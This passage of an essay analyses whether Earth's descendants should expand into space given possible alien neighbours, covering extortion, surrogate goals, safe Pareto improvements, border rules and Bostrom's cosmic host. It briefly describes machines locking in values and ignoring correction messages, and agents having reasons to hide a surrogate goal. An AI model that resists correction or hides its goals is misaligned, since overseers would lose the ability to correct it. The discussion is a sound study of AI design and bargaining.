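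A compassionate civilization that stayed on its home planet would avoid most of these threats, because it would have little to concede, but it would also give up any chance to trade for better treatment of minds elsewhere. Earth's descendants might make such threats themselves. If they were indifferent and some of their neighbours were more compassionate, expansion would give them new victims to extort.

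### How the answer depends on the chance of neighbours

The estimates of displacement above all assume that others exist, which may not be true. If Earth's descendants are alone, they displace nobody and can take all the space they can reach, about 21 times as much as Finnveden expects them to get to first when there is competition. The possibility that they are alone therefore affects the average much more than its probability suggests. The table uses Finnveden's averages for the case where others exist and ignores conflict.

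| Chance that others exist within reach | How many times as much suffering others must cause per unit of space for expansion to reduce the total |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100 |
| 50% | 35 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.6 |

For someone who thinks the chance of neighbours is between 25% and 50%, displacement is a poor argument for expansion, because it works only if aliens are dozens of times worse than humans, and nothing known about either supports that. For someone who accepts SIA, aliens need only be about 1.6 times as bad, which is quite possible. People who count the effects of all their copies also give more weight to crowded worlds, so they end up near the bottom of the table even if they think we are probably alone.

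In the upper rows, Earth's descendants have no neighbours to fight, so most of the suffering that expansion adds would come from how they treated their own workers, animals and simulations. Where other civilizations exist, Earth's expansion would probably add to conflict, unless Earth's descendants are much better at avoiding fights and threats than the civilizations they displace.

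## What research before launch could accomplish

Contact is probably hundreds of millions of years away, so research on how to handle it might seem to have no deadline. Whether it has one depends on how much people at home can still change after the first ships leave. A ship travelling at speed v is a distance vt from home after t years. A message sent D years after launch travels at light speed, so it has covered c(t − D) by then. It catches the ship when the two distances are equal, which happens at

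t = D / (1 − v/c)

years after launch. If engineers find a mistake 1,000 years after launching ships at 0.8c, their correction arrives 5,000 years after launch, when the ships are 4,000 light years away. At 0.99c, a correction sent after a million years arrives 100 million years after launch.

By the same formula, if contact comes T years after launch, a correction must leave home within T(1 − v/c) years of launch to arrive in time. The last column of the table again assumes that two civilizations start at the same moment, a billion light years apart.

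| Speed of frontier | Correction sent after 1,000 years arrives after | Correction sent after a million years arrives after | Last correction that arrives before contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 2,000 years | 2 million years | 500 million years |
| 0.8c | 5,000 years | 5 million years | 125 million years |
| 0.9c | 10,000 years | 10 million years | 56 million years |
| 0.99c | 100,000 years | 100 million years | 5 million years |

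Even if the spacecraft travelled at 0.99c, Earth's descendants would have five million years after launch to think about bargaining. News of a particular alien neighbour would reach Earth too late to inform the corrections they sent, but those corrections could include better general rules.

### What a later message cannot change

All this assumes that the ships, and the settlements they found, follow the messages they receive. Machines with fixed values will ignore requests to adopt different ones, and machines that have bound themselves to a demand will ignore advice to soften it. Machines that make decisions in a flawed way may also dismiss the arguments that would correct the flaw. The urgent question is therefore what the builders make permanent, including whether the ships accept corrections at all.

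Making everything open to correction is risky too. Any channel that people on Earth can use to rewrite a ship's rules could also be used by an enemy, and hostile messages are among the few attacks that distance doesn't make harder. Society on Earth might also change for the worse. And a neighbouring civilization would have little reason to trust a promise of peace if a message from Earth could cancel it. Builders would have to decide who may send corrections, how the ships will recognize them, and which few rules nobody may change.

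Some of these choices may come well before any launch. Tristan Cook, in his report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that his results matter now mainly for the design of artificial general intelligence, even though a civilization that meets another in hundreds of millions of years will know far more than we do. He thinks humanity will probably hand control of the future to such a system, deliberately or by accident, and that some of its features may then be permanent. Neighbouring civilizations would presumably be run by similar systems, and people today might be able to make conflict between these systems less likely.

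If Cook is right, the deadline for this research is the day someone builds a system that controls what happens afterwards and can't be corrected. Waiting for astronomers to find an alien civilization first won't help. In the universe that fits best under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the chance that light from an expanding civilization reaches Earth in the next century is about one in twenty million.

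### Clifton's agenda

For ways to address the problem, Cook points to *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 research programme, written by Jesse Clifton. The programme is about conflict between powerful AI systems on Earth and draws on fields from international relations to machine learning. It covers strategy and governance, how agents can make credible promises, mechanisms for peaceful bargaining, and experiments on the AI systems of the time. In the preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

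The work on promises and bargaining would carry over to aliens best, because the logic of threats doesn't depend on who makes them. Methods that rely on a shared background would be less useful, because two AI systems built on Earth would probably have learned from much of the same text and could use the same programming language, while systems from separate civilizations would share neither. Anyone using this research at a frontier between civilizations would have to check each method for hidden dependence on shared conventions.

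### Deflecting threats

A *surrogate goal* is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what an agent really cares about, and it does no harm if it is thwarted. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first account of it a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of a woman who fears death threats and makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere, and if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

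The earlier extortion example shows how this would work between civilizations. A demands 30 from B and threatens a harm that B counts as a loss of 40. A would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. Suppose B has built its machines to treat some pointless act as equally bad, and A would also lose 5 by carrying out that act. The table gives the gains and losses of A and B, in that order, measured by what B's founders cared about.

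| | B concedes | B refuses and A carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threat against what B cares about | +30, −30 | −5, −40 |
| Threat against the surrogate goal | +30, −30 | −5, 0 |

If B concedes half the time, A gains an average of 12.5 from either threat, while B loses an average of 35 from the real threat and 15 from the surrogate one. Under the surrogate threat, B still gives up resources when it concedes, but nobody suffers when bargaining fails.

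A has no reason yet to prefer the surrogate, since both threats are worth the same. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats. If B concedes to real threats 49% of the time instead of 50%, a real threat is worth 12.15 to A and a surrogate threat 12.5. The drawback is that B then responds differently from before to any threatener who doesn't understand the surrogate.

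The surrogate should also leave threats exactly as attractive as they were. If A lost only 2 by carrying out the pointless act, it would expect to gain from threats whenever B conceded more than one time in sixteen, instead of one in seven, so A would make more of them. If A lost 10, it would go back to the real threat. Baumann also warns that threateners would have a reason to punish a change that makes threats less rewarding, and that they would do so by targeting the original goal.

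Setting this balance precisely requires knowing the threatener's circumstances. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows what it would lose by carrying out each kind of threat, for example through damage to its reputation. Strangers on Earth normally face this problem, and it would be much worse between species that don't know what the other can easily make.

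For threats to create suffering minds, a natural surrogate would be an equally large computation that contains no minds. Any threatener would need the same machines and energy for either. But A could prove it had run the surrogate by sending the answer to a puzzle that takes that much computation to solve, whereas it would struggle to prove to a distant neighbour that a mind was in pain. The surrogate threat would therefore be more believable than the real one and would win more concessions. B could correct for this by treating the computation as less bad, but then it would have to estimate how far it would have believed the real threat. It may be worth conceding somewhat more to avoid having any victims.

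Once an agent has a surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide the goal, since anyone who learns of it can exploit it. The agent also has a reason to drop the goal or to deflect threats onto another surrogate. Baumann notes that announcing the change is easier before making it, and that builders could avoid some of these difficulties by giving an AI system the goal from the start. This is a good reason to do the work before launch.

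Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether present AI systems can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tested whether language models would respond to both in the same way. Simply instructing a model to do so worked poorly. Training it on examples worked best, and a three-step method came close. In that method, one copy of the model detects a threat to burn money, another translates it into the corresponding normal threat, and a third responds without knowing about the surrogate, so it can't refuse to give in on the grounds that burning money does no harm.

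Oesterheld and colleagues also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn for other reasons, to see whether the models had started to care about burning money in general. The three-step method shifted the models' choices by at most 1–5 percentage points, and training on examples shifted them by about 9. The models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were old by 2026, and they could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the equivalent response is much harder to identify when the target can also act to limit the damage, as a business might answer negative advertising with its own, or when a threat draws in a third party. Both complications could arise at a frontier between galaxies.

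### Replacing war with something cheaper

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents will bargain that leaves every party at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. A surrogate goal is one example. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea for cases where people send delegates to bargain for them and can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do.

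DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two parties who would otherwise fight over territory, but who tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead. Each side's chance of getting the territory in the lottery equals its chance of winning the war. In the border dispute, where a war with even odds was worth 35 to each side, the lottery is worth 50. The sides don't have to agree about what is fair, and neither gives up any bargaining power.

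In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, each side hands its decision to a computer program, and the programs can read each other. Each program has a default, which is what it would have done without renegotiation, such as demanding 60 of the 100. If both programs are set to renegotiate, they work out the outcome of their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. A program that offers to renegotiate therefore loses nothing against one that doesn't, as long as nobody punishes the offer. The paper proves that players who are sure the offer won't be punished never lower their own expected payoff by adding it.

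The scheme is well suited to resolving the incompatible demands that make commitment races dangerous, but it doesn't address every cause of war. If one side is too confident of winning, no lottery or division of the territory will satisfy both.

Both programs also have to choose the same improvement, which could restart the argument. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. They show that each player can then secure at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those that can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off. In their example, two assistants schedule a meeting and each prefers a different time. Meeting at either time is worth at least 1 to both, and failing to agree is worth 0, so each is sure of at least 1. But two civilizations can divide a region in any proportion, and one efficient outcome gives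 the other side everything. Each side's guaranteed minimum is therefore nothing, although the two may still find an improvement.

Another problem is reading an alien's program. McAfee's classic design cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which no alien would send. The renegotiating programs are more flexible, but each still has to recognize that the other is of the same kind. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other perfectly, and leave relaxing that assumption to later work.

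Nobody has to solve this before launch, but builders would have to avoid making it impossible to solve later, and they could easily fail to. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems, or the people directing them, might lock in commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. For example, someone who wants to look tough might order a fleet never to change its demand, whatever the other side offers.

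### Refusing to give in

A simpler policy is never to concede to extortion. If A is certain that B will refuse, A expects to lose 5 by making a threat. But A gains on average if B concedes more than one time in seven, so the policy deters A only if A is more than about 86% sure that B will refuse. If A would lose only 0.01 when B refuses a threat to create suffering minds, A has to be more than 99.97% sure.

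Refusal is a poor policy against the threats that would cause the most suffering. If civilization B promised to refuse all threats, a neighbour that was 99% convinced B would keep its promise would still gain by threatening. B would refuse, and the neighbour would carry out its threat. A civilization that always conceded would lose resources every time, but there would be no victims. Refusal also depends on how B defines a threat. If two civilizations claim the same galaxy, a machine built to refuse extortion may reject an offer that the other side considers reasonable.

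Even if we announce a policy of refusing threats early, it may come too late. A neighbour that began expanding a hundred million years before us may already have committed its ships to making threats without considering how we would respond. Refusal deters only those who take it into account before deciding whether to threaten, either because they have heard of it or because they predicted it. Baumann lists refusal among the measures that might provoke punishment, though he doesn't rule it out. He suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate. That order seems right, and it means that giving the first ships a refusal policy without a surrogate goal could do more harm than good.

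### Forecasting what aliens value

Research on alien values could improve both policies by estimating how many neighbours would make threats and how many would care about suffering. Its supporters say it should be no harder than modelling how fast aliens spread. Biologists already study how life might evolve elsewhere, but hardly anyone has asked what such life would want. Buhler offers one forecast, arguing that competition for space favours civilizations with little concern for suffering. The argument relies on selection, which should operate everywhere, rather than on observations.

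One objection is that Earth's descendants will make better forecasts than we can, because they will be far more intelligent and able to observe many planets. This is convincing for bargaining, since their forecasts could reach the frontier by message, like any other correction, up to 125 million years after launch in the example at 0.8c.

That argument is less convincing for the decision to launch at all, because ships that copy themselves may be impossible to recall. Whether expansion increases total suffering depends partly on how aliens would treat the minds in the space that Earth's descendants took. If neighbours certainly exist, the break-even point was aliens about 1.6 times as harmful per unit of space as Earth's descendants. With only one example of a technological species, even showing that the ratio lies between a tenth and ten would be an achievement for forecasters today. That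 range includes the break-even point, so it wouldn't settle the question, and waiting for a better answer loses very little territory.

### Borders and inspection

News travels too slowly along a growing border for settlements to learn from each other's encounters with aliens, so every settlement needs its border rules in advance. The rules could be that whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it, that ships turn back from galaxies that already show signs of construction, and that a single clash doesn't start a war elsewhere. Game theorists could study which rules an alien civilization would be most likely to guess, and which would still hold after an accident.

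Rules of this kind help only if each side can see whether the other is following them. Neither can inspect the other's interior, so a sensible treaty would deal with what is visible from the border. One possibility is a strip in which neither side builds, where any construction would be a warning. For a territory 500 million light years in radius, leaving the outer million light years empty gives up about 0.6% of the volume, and leaving the outer ten million empty gives up about 6%. The other side, or a faction on one's own, would also be tempted to settle the strip.

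Earth could send most of these rules after launch. But if the first ships have already filled the frontier with systems that nobody else can understand, it would be hard to add machinery that aliens can inspect. Nobody knows whether any design could convince an alien inspector, but testing designs between AI systems made by rival developers on Earth would at least show whether they work in an easier case.

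### Bostrom's cosmic host

Earth's descendants could try to fit in with existing rules instead of inventing their own. Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) uses the term *cosmic host* for whatever powers have preferences or agreements that dominate at the largest scale. These powers could be old civilizations, superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks there probably is such a host because one could exist in several ways. For example, we may be living in a simulation, or the universe may be infinite and so contain countless advanced civilizations. He considers it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any other civilization.

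Bostrom argues that if members of the host have developed shared norms, we have moral and practical reasons to respect those norms. He proposes building AI that would become a "good cosmic citizen", meaning one that cooperates and doesn't insist on its own norms. He adds that we don't know how the host would divide influence, for example by civilization or by energy, and that we shouldn't insist on the scheme we find fairest. That advice would have prevented the imagined war between two systems that each treated its own idea of fairness as final.

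A critic writing in 2026 broke the proposal into interdependent assumptions: advanced civilizations reason in roughly similar ways, some of them coordinate over vast distances, they have stable preferences about the universe as a whole, those preferences give us reasons to act, and our AI systems can discover them. The last assumption looks weakest, since reasoning alone may not reveal whether a host exists. The critic also tested whether written principles could steer current language models towards cosmic norms. In early results, model families differed, and the principles didn't easily remove the models' tendency to favor human interests.

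Bostrom's paper also makes a less speculative suggestion. He observes that human values are easy to satisfy with limited resources, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. AI systems with unlimited appetites for resources would make worse neighbours. In the border example, a civilization that valued territory in proportion to the square of its share preferred peace only if it got more than 59 of the 100. If its satisfaction instead grows with the square root of its share, and it loses the same 15 from war, it prefers peace with any share above about 12.

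Such a civilization will often get less than half, because a stubborn neighbour who knows its preferences can demand nearly everything. That is a poor result for anyone who values territory, but a much better one for someone who mainly wants to avoid war. Unlike cosmic norms, this approach requires no knowledge of aliens, but someone must choose the goals before they become permanent.

### Whether wiser successors could do this instead

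The best argument against starting this research now is that people or machines a thousand years from now will be far better at all of it. The calculation of when signals overtake ships supports this argument. Waiting would also lose very little. In the earlier example, a civilization that delayed launch by ten million years lost about 2.4% of its volume, so a delay of a thousand years would reduce its volume by about 0.0002%. Someone who expects Earth's descendants to stay open to argument, and to control their own launches, should leave most of the work to them.

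It is uncertain whether our successors will deal with this problem, and present choices might affect whether they do. Successors can be more intelligent without caring more about suffering. Bostrom similarly argues that we can leave decisions about cosmic norms to a later stage of civilization if that stage will be disposed to follow them, but that otherwise what we decide now may matter a great deal. One group could also launch while others are still thinking, and its ships would keep any head start.

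Bostrom adds that some reasons for cooperating exist only while one is ignorant. Suppose a civilization is equally likely to turn out to be the stronger or the weaker side in the border dispute. War would be worth 70 to the stronger side, which would have an 85% chance of winning, and nothing to the weaker side. The average is 35, so a civilization that doesn't yet know which side it will be should prefer an even split. Once it learns that it is the stronger side, it will want at least 70. Wiser successors who know their own strength may therefore be less willing than we are to accept a fair rule. But committing to an even split is good for a civilization only if its neighbour has committed to it too, and nobody can arrange that in advance.

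### Measures that work without the other side

Aliens will not have read this research, so policies that both sides must adopt could fail entirely. Renegotiating programs can sensibly fall back on what they would have done anyway. Border rules cope less well, because a civilization that leaves a strip empty loses it if its neighbour doesn't do the same. A surrogate goal doesn't require the neighbour to change, but the neighbour must understand the goal and believe it is real. A neighbour that thinks the goal is a trick will threaten the original goal instead, which Baumann argues is no worse than having no surrogate.

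Other measures don't require the aliens' cooperation. Earth's descendants could refuse to make threats, which would halve the number of threats if each side in a meeting is equally likely to be the one that threatens. In their own war effort, they could avoid using workers that suffer. They could also avoid running detailed simulations of alien life in which the animals can feel. A ban on making threats would give up concessions that a ruthless civilization would win. It should still allow defence against attack, which requires distinguishing deterrence from extortion, and that is hard to do when galaxies are disputed.

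The table ranks the research by how much of it has to be done before launch, or before someone builds an AI system that can't be corrected.

| Work | What can't wait | Value if aliens have done nothing similar |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping ships open to correction | Nearly all of it: who may send corrections and what they may change | Full |
| Choosing goals that are easy to satisfy, and banning threats | Most of it, if goals become permanent | Full for the ban, partial for the goals |
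| Safe Pareto improvements | Avoiding commitments that would rule them out | None, but little is lost |
| Surrogate goals | Installing one, or leaving room for it | Depends on whether aliens understand and believe it |
| Border and verification rules | Building machines that strangers could inspect | Small |
| Refusing extortion | Little, since builders should install a surrogate goal first | Depends on whether aliens believe it |
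| Forecasting alien values | Only what affects the decision to launch | Full, if the forecasts are any good |
| Fitting cosmic norms | Only a disposition not to insist on one's own rules | Depends on whether such norms exist |

The order would change if ships couldn't receive corrections, because the work in every row would have to be finished before launch, including forecasts and border rules that people today have little hope of getting right. That makes the first row worth more than the others combined. Engineers could begin on it without knowing anything about aliens, and colonies from Earth that had to settle their own disputes would need it too.
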